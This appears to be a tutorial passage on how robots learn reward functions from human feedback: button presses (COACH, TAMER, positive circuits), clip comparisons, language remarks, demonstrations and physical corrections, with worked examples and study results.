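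MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this approximation and called it COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Actor-critic algorithms normally have two parts, a policy that acts and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each action went than expected. In COACH the person replaces the critic, and each press changes the policy directly:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}$$

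Here $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable numbers and $f$ is the press. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the direction of change in $\theta$ that makes the action more likely. A positive press moves $\theta$ in that direction, and a negative press moves it the opposite way. Dividing by the action's probability keeps common actions from getting extra adjustment just because the robot takes them often. If the presses equal the advantage on average, this process converges to a policy that no small change can improve.

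The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the co-authors, used a game controller with buttons for −1, +1 and +4. COACH matched each press to the robot's situation 0.2 seconds earlier and also gave fading credit to the actions before that. The credit halved about every half second for presses of −1 and +1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so the trainer could use +4 to reward a whole sequence at once.

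The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget old behaviour when it learned something new. In one demonstration, the trainer used a burst of rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove off.

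TAMER treats each reward as a sample of the correct score. If the burst had raised the predicted score for staying to 5 and the score for driving was 3, single +1 presses would pull the score for staying towards 1 and eventually below the score for driving. In COACH, any positive press makes staying more likely. The trainer knew how both algorithms worked and taught in a style that suits COACH, so the comparison doesn't show how the two would do with ordinary users.

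Shah and colleagues used simulated trainers on a 10-by-10 grid to compare the algorithms. TAMER did badly with one-step rewards and had difficulty with advantage. Q-learning, a standard reward-summing learner, and a modified version of COACH both did well with rewards, labels and advantage. They modified COACH because the original ignores the discount factor. The original chooses 4 points now and 10 a step later over roughly 10 points now, even when the discount factor is below 0.6 and the immediate 10 is worth more.

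### Positive circuits

Simulated trainers give consistent feedback, but people praise more than they punish. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) added up the button presses of 46 people who trained TAMER on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly praise to agents that cleared fewer than ten lines per game. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers praised more often than they punished during the first quarter of training, when the robot was usually at its worst.

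With this bias, a robot that sums presses can get stuck in a loop, like the walking robot that paced back and forth for its bonus. Knox and Stone call a loop that pays more praise than punishment a positive circuit. With an average of 0.5 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.5 = 50$$

Reaching the goal ends both the task and the praise, so the robot avoids the goal unless the trainer's reward for arriving outweighs the loop's discounted value of 50. Without discounting, the loop has infinite value, and no reward for arriving is large enough.

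Knox and Stone used models of the feedback given by 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a learner maximise the praise each model predicted. All 19 cars performed as badly as the task allowed with a discount factor of 1, and 18 did with 0.99. They also collected more predicted praise than when they drove well. However, the trainers had taught a robot that considered only immediate presses, and they might have pressed differently for one that planned ahead.

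To address this, a second experiment had 42 people train a robot in a small maze, with the discount factor set to one of five values from the start. The higher the value, the less often the robot reached the goal. Trainers partly adapted, and one whose robot had a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a loop in which praise outweighed punishment.

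Correct-action labels can produce the same loop. Shah and colleagues prove that a robot that sums such labels will learn the trainer's intended policy, but the proof assumes the labels continue forever. If the task ends at the goal, a robot three steps away can collect three labels by walking there. It can collect more by pacing back and forth indefinitely, which earns one label every other step.

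The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor to zero, as TAMER does. The robot then ignores future praise, so it has no incentive to repeat the loop to collect more. But the trainer has to teach every step, because the presses can only convey which actions to take, not the goal. If someone blocks the route the robot has learned, it can't work out another way to the goal.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, made the task endless. When the robot reached the goal, they sent it back to the start and counted praise from the next trip toward its total, so reaching the goal no longer meant losing future praise. Robots trained this way generally did well with any discount factor below 1. They also showed signs of having learned where the goal was, not just the steps to it.

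This remedy depended on a very small world, in which the robot knew where each action would take it and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. Most practical algorithms concentrate their updates on situations near the current one. When Knox and Stone restricted updates this way, performance fell even in the endless task, apparently because of the excess praise again.

Making every press negative would give the robot a reason to finish quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because a robot doesn't always have a goal to reach. A robot balancing a pole, for instance, would learn to drop the pole as soon as possible.

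In theory, advantage feedback also prevents the problem, because advantages average to zero under the robot's own policy, so a habitual loop would earn no net reward. But 45 people gave more praise than punishment, some of them to very poor Tetris players, so they were probably not reporting advantages. COACH offers little protection if the presses are biased, because Shah and colleagues proved that their variant of it maximises the discounted sum of any fixed rewards it gets.

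### How people use the buttons

People also press "good" to influence what comes next. Drawing on work by Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) and others, Broekens distinguishes between feedback on past actions, anticipatory feedback, and attempts to direct the robot's attention in *Robot Learning from Feedback*. Someone who presses "good" as an arm nears a mug may mean "yes, pick that up". TAMER would credit whatever the arm was doing half a second earlier, which might have been a wrong turn. Broekens suggests that anticipatory signals should affect the robot's choice of its next action instead of counting as reward.

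Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) concluded that people use rewards and punishments to communicate rather than to reinforce. Shah and colleagues cite this work as evidence that trainers don't typically give one-step rewards. The finding counts against connecting the button to a standard reinforcement learner, which is the most obvious design. Someone who presses the button to communicate what to do has no reason to check whether the presses add up to a sensible total.

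Many teachers prefer to tell the robot what to do some of the time. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) reports that most people in initial studies by Chi and Malle combined instructions with scores when they trained an agent to behave appropriately in a medical setting. Hsiung and colleagues designed a robot that learns from both. When the teacher names the right action, the robot adjusts its reward weights to make that action more likely. When the teacher gives a score, the robot makes its last action more or less likely, in proportion to the score. The score update is much like the COACH update, except that it changes a reward function and the policy follows from that.

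In tests of the method, simulated teachers gave instructions and scores to a robot on a grid, where it had to reach a goal and stay out of forbidden rooms. More instructions tended to reduce violations, while more scores tended to increase the robot's success at reaching the goal. A mix of 70% instructions and 30% scores was the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. The simulated teachers chose between the two at random, whereas people probably have reasons for their choice.

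Advantage scores worked poorly in these tests. A robot that planned far ahead reached the goal but often broke the rules, while one that planned only a short way ahead kept the rules but rarely reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the teacher judging long-term consequences while the robot treated each score as the immediate consequence of its last action.

People who are busy with their own task may hardly press the buttons at all. Candon told AIhub about a study in which people played a version of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They could give it positive or negative feedback to make it a better teammate, but they gave little because they were concentrating on the game. The robot reminded them to give feedback, either "so I can be a better teammate" or "so we can be a better team". The "we" version didn't produce more feedback, but people felt that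 the feedback they gave was more helpful. Candon now combines button feedback with evidence from what people do.

Silence can also mean that the trainer is satisfied or has given up. Most of the Tetris trainers in 2009 stopped pressing by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player further. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from a silent trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an alternative, SABL, that learns how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. If a trainer nearly always punishes mistakes but seldom praises, SABL can treat silence as a sign that the action was right.

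## Choosing between two pieces of robot behaviour

The meaning of a "good" button press depends partly on what the robot did earlier. A comparison removes some of this ambiguity. The person watches two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, without needing a scale or a standard that stays fixed over time. They also don't have to operate the robot. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that people often find it easier to pick the better of two trajectories than to guide a robot arm through the task by hand.

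### From choices to a reward model

Learning from comparisons usually runs in a loop:

1. The robot acts, and a program saves clips of what it did.
2. A person watches two clips and picks one, or reports no preference.
3. The program adjusts a reward model so that clips people picked score higher than clips they rejected.
4. A learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model, and the new policy supplies clips for the next round.

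The loop has to repeat because a robot that improves gets into situations that the earlier clips never showed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) made this approach popular. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons each. People can judge only what the clip shows, and in one simulation they mistakenly thought a gripper was grasping an object.

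The third step uses the noisily rational choice model with just two options, known as the Bradley-Terry model. If $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the total rewards of the two clips, the probability that the person picks $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

As is common, this version leaves out the rationality coefficient $\beta$.

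The best-fitting reward model is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})\big)$$

A "no preference" answer counts as half a vote for each clip. With a linear reward, one step down the slope of this loss changes the weights by

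$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(1 - P)\,\big(\phi_{\text{chosen}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. A choice that the model already expected therefore changes little.

The arm that carries coffee past a laptop currently has weights of 1, −1 and −1 for laptop distance, path length and tilt, so the direct path scores −7 and the detour −10. The owner, whose weights are 3, −1 and −1, picks the detour. The model gave that choice a probability of $\sigma(-3)$, or 4.7%, so the loss is 3.05. The detour's features exceed the direct path's by 2, 4 and 1, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the update changes the weights to 1.19, −0.62 and −0.90. The detour now scores 1 below the direct path instead of 3, which raises the probability of the owner's choice to 27% and lowers the loss to 1.31.

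The prediction improved, but mostly because the wrong weight changed. The owner differs from the robot only in caring more about the laptop, yet the weight on path length changed twice as much as the weight on laptop distance, because the two paths differ more in length. The robot needs further comparisons, between paths that differ in other ways, to correct the weight on path length.

### Choosing the next question

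A choice between two behaviours provides at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Identifying one reward function among 1,000 therefore takes at least ten answers, even if the person never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. Most questions yield less information, so researchers have looked for ways to select more informative ones.

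Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule called volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). When the robot applies Bayes' rule to an answer, the candidates' probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them. The shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. The robot asks the question that removes the most volume in the worse of the two cases:

$$\max_{Q}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[1 - P(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

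Here $Q$ is a pair of clips and $q$ is one of the two possible answers.

With the logistic choice model, this rule gives the highest possible score to a question that compares two identical clips. The volumes removed by the two answers add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed one half, and identical clips reach that limit because everyone picks each of them half the time. A designer can exclude identical clips, but clips that differ only in ways nobody cares about score almost as well. People can't answer such questions reliably, and their answers give no information about their weights.

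Information gain fixes this by subtracting the person's own uncertainty from the robot's:

$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that the first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the second is the person's. A good question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

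Suppose the robot has only two candidates, which it considers equally likely: the owner who worries about the laptop, and a coffee drinker with weights 1, −1 and −1.

| | Direct path or detour? | Two identical clips |
|---|---|---|
| Worried owner picks the detour (or first clip) | 73% | 50% |
| Coffee drinker picks the detour (or first clip) | 5% | 50% |
| Volume removed in the worse case | 0.39 | 0.50 |
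| Information gain | 0.41 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal favours the useless question, while information gain gives it a score of zero.

Bıyık, who helped develop the information-gain method, reports that it was ten times more data-efficient than the methods of the time, including volume removal. The method also gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking, and it can use "about the same" as an answer. However, the robot has to run a new optimisation before each question, so Bıyık's group later had it prepare questions in batches, chosen to be informative and different from one another.

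### Summed reward or regret

The loss above assumes that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one, although almost anyone would choose the first.

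Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people compare regret instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{summed reward} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from state $s$. Here that is minus the distance to the goal. The clip that moves towards the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the other has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces summed reward in the logistic formula, the model predicts that people pick the first clip 98% of the time.

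The same reasoning applies to a clip that stops just before a speeding car hits a wall. It has a higher summed reward than a clip in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape, because the first clip ends before the impact.

To see which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Driving on roads cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

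Each model's score was its average loss on choices it hadn't seen. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while summed reward gave 0.62 and regret gave 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choices people actually made. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. A more telling result is that people's choices still depended on how good the van's start and end positions were, even when the difference in summed reward between two clips stayed the same.

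The difference between the models mattered most when data was scarce. Both led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with about 20 to 90. The summed-reward model had an advantage even in this comparison, because the researchers had collected a second batch of clips solely to help it. Without those clips, its policies did worse than random driving.

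If people choose between clips by summed reward, comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. For example, rewards of −1 and +1 per step predict the same choices, but −1 makes a robot hurry to the goal and +1 makes it stay away forever. Many researchers avoid the problem by making every task last a fixed time. If people choose by regret instead, this fix is unnecessary, because the constant changes which behaviour is best and therefore changes the regrets.

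The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. It also assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even when the ticket wins. The learner also has to estimate the best achievable return for every candidate reward function. The experiment doesn't settle how people judge real robots, because the van drivers knew the exact price of everything, unlike someone who watches a robot fold laundry.

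If people do go by regret, most existing systems have misread their answers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens then. A learner that assumes summed reward actually learns the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other. (The advantage in COACH compares an action with the robot's current policy, whereas this one compares it with the best policy.)

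If the learner gets these numbers exactly right, treating them as reward does no harm. The best possible total from any state is zero, and only a robot that always takes the best action achieves it. This is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, so the robot can choose the best action by looking only at the next reward. This may explain why the summed-reward model works so well in practice despite fitting people's choices poorly.

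Small errors in the learned score can spoil this. Suppose a step towards the goal scores 0.1 instead of 0, and a step back scores −0.05. Each round trip then earns 0.05, so a robot that adds up its rewards can gain more by stepping back and forth than by reaching the goal. The same loop appeared in the button experiments, where it was caused by too much praise. Knox and colleagues recommend the simpler method of taking the highest-scoring action in each state without adding up scores. TAMER uses its predictions of button presses the same way.

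### Comparing along named axes

Neither model of choice helps much when a person likes different things about each clip. In one task, a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate. One clip shows it delivering the toast but handling it with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic. Another shows it using the spatula properly but dropping the toast. To pick a winner, the person must make a trade-off that the robot does not observe, and they may make it differently next time.

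Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people compare the two attempts separately on speed, hygiene, smoothness or any other quality they can name. One reward model handles all these axes. It is a vision-language model that takes in the video and the name of an axis and returns a score, and it trains on the usual logistic loss, added up over the axes:

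$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \sum_{k} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{better on } l_k \mid l_k) - r(\text{worse on } l_k \mid l_k)\big)$$

Here $l_k$ is the name of an axis. Because the name is ordinary text, the model can use what it learns about "speed" when someone else writes "fast". Training excludes ties.

The policy learns to imitate every recorded attempt, good or bad. Each attempt's instruction includes its separate scores, which are never merged into one number. For example, the instruction for a clumsy attempt might be to put toast on a plate with low hygiene and average speed. When the robot is in use, an operator writes the scores they want into the instruction, and the policy produces behaviour to match. The robot then collects new attempts for people to compare.

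Torne and colleagues tested this on a Franka arm with two cameras, giving each method 20 attempts per task. Two of the alternatives used no preferences. One imitated the original demonstrations, and the other also imitated the robot's successful attempts. Two more used a single "overall quality" preference and trained the policy in the same way as the new method. One of these had as many video pairs as the new method, and the other had roughly as many separate judgements.

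| Success rate | Set a table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitation plus successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more judgements | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Freeform preferences | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

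The 38-point gain over the best alternative is large, but the bowl task inflates it. That task tests whether an operator can direct the robot to one of three bowls after training. A single quality score cannot express which bowl the operator wants, so the alternatives scored near chance. Without that task, freeform preferences average 73% and the best alternative averages 40%, still a gap of 33 points.

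The experiment was "freeform" only in the toast task, where people wrote their own axes. The researchers fixed the axes in advance for the other three tasks. People used 41 different labels over 295 pairs of toast videos, which suggests why they might want to write their own. Those labels fell into six broad topics. In the shorts task, people's attention moved from whether each fold happened to wrinkles and alignment as the robot got better.

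The researchers separated the effect of the axes from that of the policy training in a simulated task, where the robot had to put two objects into the right boxes in the right order without dropping them. Policies trained on freeform preferences succeeded 84% of the time and those trained on overall preferences 79%, a difference within the margin of error. When the researchers kept the separate axes but used the average of the scores to weight the training examples, success fell to 18%. Most of the benefit in this task therefore came from training a policy to follow requested scores.

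The separate axes mattered more in another simulation, where they let the robot combine two qualities that never occurred together in its data. The robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs, and the demonstrations included fast and slow trips to the left peg but only slow trips to the right one. When asked for high scores on both "right peg" and "speed", it made the right-hand trip in 253 time steps, compared with about 390 using overall preferences.

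Each label took about half as long to collect as an overall preference, because one viewing of the videos yields several labels. But a pair with five labels takes nearly three times as long as a pair with one. The operator also has to choose sensible target scores, so the trade-off between speed and care remains. The operator can now see and change it, though.

### "Go slower"

A person can use language to say what they want changed after watching only one attempt. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns from remarks such as "move farther from the stove".

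The robot first has to learn what such remarks mean. The researchers paired up trajectories and labelled each pair with a sentence about one difference, such as "move faster" when the second was faster. These labels describe the difference and don't express a preference. Two neural networks then turn trajectories and sentences into lists of numbers, $\phi$ for a trajectory and $\psi$ for a sentence. Training makes the sentence point in the direction of the change:

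$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

In two simulated environments, the sentence pointed the right way for 85% and 83% of new pairs.

When a person comments on an attempt, the robot adds the numbers that represent the comment to those that represent the attempt. The sum, $\phi + \psi$, represents an imaginary trajectory that is like the attempt but, for example, farther from the stove. The robot treats the comment as a preference for the imaginary trajectory over the real one and updates its reward model with the ordinary comparison loss.

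It also uses the fact that the person could have said something else. Someone who mentions the stove probably cares more about it than about speed at that moment. The robot therefore treats the remark as a further set of choices, in each of which the person prefers the imagined change to one that another remark would have produced. In simulation, the two kinds of inference together worked better than either alone.

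In a user study, ten people trained a small robot arm to take a spoon from the wall of a toy kitchen without passing over a pan. Each person gave remarks for 20 rounds and comparisons for 20 rounds, in varying order. Their average survey scores were 23.9% higher for remarks, and they took 11.3% less time per answer, even though they had to type. Nine people found remarks time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for remarks.

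Every five rounds, people also rated the trajectory the robot currently ranked highest. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with remarks, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth rounds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the dip may be due to chance in a small group, or that people were more lenient after watching only five attempts.

The test also suited the method, because the instructions told people to consider speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, the same three things the robot had learned sentences about. The robot could have made little use of remarks about other objects, and it couldn't handle a remark like "be careful around that stove", which doesn't say what to change.

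In the 2025 journal version, Hirota and colleagues added active questioning. The robot uses information gain to choose which attempt to show next, based on how people with different weights would probably comment on it. This helped in simulation. With ten new participants, survey scores were 8.31% higher than when the robot showed random attempts, but ratings of its best trajectory did not differ significantly. The robot had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20, so the chosen and random sets must have overlapped heavily.

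An instruction such as "go slower" gives the direction of a change but not its size. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, describe language as efficient but imprecise, while comparisons are precise but need a lot of data. To make a four-legged robot move expressively, they start with a language model's guess at what the instruction means and refine it with comparisons.

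## Demonstrations and physical corrections

A person can also show a robot what they want by taking hold of its arm. In a demonstration, they guide the freely moving arm through the whole task. In a correction, they push, pull or twist the arm while the robot is carrying out its own plan, to change part of the motion. Either can give the robot far more information than a choice between two clips, but the robot has to infer which properties of the motion the person cared about.

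### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a demonstration as a choice among all the paths the person could have taken. The probability of a path grows exponentially with its reward:

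$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)}{\sum_{\xi'} \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi')\big)}$$

This is the noisily rational choice model with $\beta$ set to 1 and every possible path as an option. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average features as a set of demonstrations. The maximum-entropy distribution is the most spread out of these, so it assumes as little as possible about the person beyond those averages. The formula fits tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome. If the mug might slip, nobody can choose a whole path in advance, so later versions model the choice of each action instead.

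To find the weights, the learner makes the demonstration as probable as it can. The logarithm of the probability is the demonstration's reward minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, and its slope is

$$\nabla_w \log P(\xi_{\text{demo}} \mid w) = \phi(\xi_{\text{demo}}) - \sum_{\xi} P(\xi \mid w)\,\phi(\xi)$$

The first term is the features of the demonstration. The second is the average features of the paths that the current weights predict.

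Suppose the owner who worries about the laptop guides the arm along the detour. The robot still has weights of 1, −1 and −1 and considers three paths.

| | Direct path | Middle path | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Path length | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Mug tilt | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward under current weights | −7 | −9 | −10 |
| Predicted probability | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

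The predicted averages are 2.20 for laptop distance, 8.40 for length and 1.16 for tilt. The detour exceeds them by 1.80, 3.60 and 0.84. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.18, −0.64 and −0.92, and the predicted probability of the detour rises to 19%.

The learner repeats this step until the predicted features match the demonstrated ones. With only one demonstration, a perfect match would require the robot to predict the detour with certainty, which would make the weights grow without limit. Designers therefore penalize large weights or stop the updates early. As in the earlier comparison, the first step changed the weight on path length most. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstration.

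A real robot arm can follow far more than three paths, and averaging over all of them is the computationally demanding part of the method. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* avoids this by generating slightly deformed copies of the demonstration and training a neural network to score the original above the copies. The network doesn't need a designer to list features, but the training assumes that the person's path is better than the deformed copies, which is doubtful for someone struggling with a heavy arm.

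### Copying the actions instead

Many robots skip the reward function and copy what the person did. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state. It is much simpler to run, because the robot never has to consider other paths. But a policy that drifts slightly off the demonstrated route reaches situations the person never showed, where its next prediction is likely to be worse, so errors build up.

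A copied policy also doesn't separately represent the person's reason for going left. If someone moves the laptop to the left side of the desk, the robot may carry the mug over it, unless its demonstrations included laptops in many places. A robot that has learned a weight on distance from the laptop can plan a new route.

The usual way to improve a robot's performance is to collect more demonstrations. Bıyık reports that specializing a large pretrained robot model typically takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations per task, usually given by remote control, and that these are slow and costly to collect outside a laboratory. Corrections are attractive partly because the robot performs most of the task itself and the person steps in only where something is wrong.

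### Learning from a push

When someone pushes the arm of a robot that works near people, the arm often gives way, then returns to its planned path once they let go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue that this response wastes information about what the person wants. Someone who pushes the arm down towards the table while it carries a mug probably wants the mug kept low for the rest of the trip, but they have to keep pushing until the arm arrives.

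Their robot first turns the push into a complete path that the person might have had in mind:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the robot's planned path, and $U_H$ contains the person's force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push smoothly over neighbouring points, so the path bends instead of kinking at one point, and $\mu$ sets how far it bends.

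The robot then assumes that the person chose the new path noisily, preferring paths with high reward that took little effort to produce:

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \propto \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi_H) - \lambda\,\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big)$$

The second term penalizes effort. It grows with the square of the distance between the two paths, and $\lambda$ sets how much the person minds pushing. Without this penalty, the model would predict that people always push the arm all the way to the ideal path.

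Scaling these values into probabilities again requires a sum over every path. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the sum by looking only near the current plan, which gives

$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, w) \approx \exp\big(w \cdot (\phi(\xi_H) - \phi(\xi_R)) - \lambda\,\lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\big)$$

They add a prior that keeps the weights near their starting values and look for the most probable weights. The effort penalty now drops out, because it doesn't contain $w$, and the update is short enough to run while the arm is moving:

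$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi_H) - \phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

This update resembles the maximum-entropy step but uses the robot's current plan in place of the average over all paths. The robot immediately plans a new path with the new weights and follows it, still giving way if the person pushes again. Unlike the maximum-entropy step, the update doesn't shrink as the robot's predictions improve, and learning stops when the person stops pushing.

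Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. People used both the learning robot and one that only behaved like a spring, on trips of 15 seconds each. With the learning robot, they pushed less hard and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they rated the learning robot 5.1 and the other 1.7. They didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One person said that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode".

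The spring was a weak baseline because it can't improve. Losey and colleagues also simulated a robot that keeps the bent path but learns no weights. A robot that updated its weights needed four corrections to stay away from a laptop, while the one that learned no weights took more corrections and more effort. Learned weights can also carry over to places the person hasn't corrected yet. For example, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also move closer to the next.

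The tasks in the ten-person study made misunderstanding unlikely because the researchers chose the right behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand, and the robot had only one weight to learn in each task.

### When one push changes two features

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug 40 centimetres above the desk and 30 centimetres from the laptop. Its reward function has the correct weight on laptop distance but zero weight on height. The owner wants the mug lower and pushes the arm down. The push also swings the mug 10 centimetres towards the laptop because of how the joints move. In the table, both features are in units of 10 centimetres and the step size is 0.5.

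| | Height above desk | Distance from laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 4 | 3 |
| Path after the push | 2 | 2 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 3 |
| Weight after updating both features | −1 | 2.5 |
| Weight after updating only the larger change | −1 | 3 |

If the robot updates both weights, it learns to keep the mug low, but it also lowers the laptop weight to 2.5. At that value, the direct path and the detour across the desk from the earlier examples score the same, so one push about height has removed the reason for the robot to take the detour. A second such push would make the direct path score better. The owner would then have to push the arm away from the laptop to restore a weight that was right to begin with.

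As a remedy, the same research group proposed in 2018 to update only one feature at a time. The robot assumes that the person meant to change a single feature and finds the one that best explains the change it saw. After some simplification, this means picking the feature that changed most and ignoring the others. The person can still correct several features by pushing at different moments. Because the rule compares changes in different quantities, its choice depends on how the designer scales them, and Losey and colleagues put all their features on a common range.

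In their simulations, updating every feature and updating only one gave the same result when the person always pushed perfectly. A person who tended to accidentally pull the arm towards their own body had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one.

The user study's results were less clear. Twelve people corrected a robot arm that was carrying a cup. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The researchers told participants how each version of the robot would interpret their pushes, but not how to push.

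When both height and angle were wrong, updating one feature at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only height was wrong, this method preserved the angle, which was already correct, but the robot's final path was significantly further from the correct height, which people were trying to fix. This is probably because whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot updated only the angle and learned nothing about height.

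In both tasks, the one-feature robot made fewer changes in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they didn't feel more successful at teaching. Losey and colleagues suggest that the method helps most when several things need correcting. The method should fail whenever an accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the owner had meant only to lower the mug, but their push lowered it by 10 centimetres and moved it 20 centimetres towards the laptop, the robot would have learned from the movement towards the laptop and ignored the lowering.

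Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, deal with coupled features by letting the person explain the push in words.

### Pushes the robot has no feature for

Both update rules assume that the push concerns something the robot can measure. If it doesn't, the robot attributes the push to features it does have, as in the earlier example about height.

The robot can use the effort that dropped out of the update to judge how much to learn from a push. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a person who wants to change a feature does so with as little effort as possible. Suppose a hard downward push moves the mug 5 centimetres away from the laptop. A light sideways push would have moved it just as far, so the person probably wasn't thinking about the laptop. If none of the robot's features makes the push look efficient, the robot should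 treat it as weak evidence and change its weights less. Bobu and colleagues report that this reduced unintended learning in a user study with a robot arm. The robot still doesn't learn what the person did want, so the person may have to keep correcting it.

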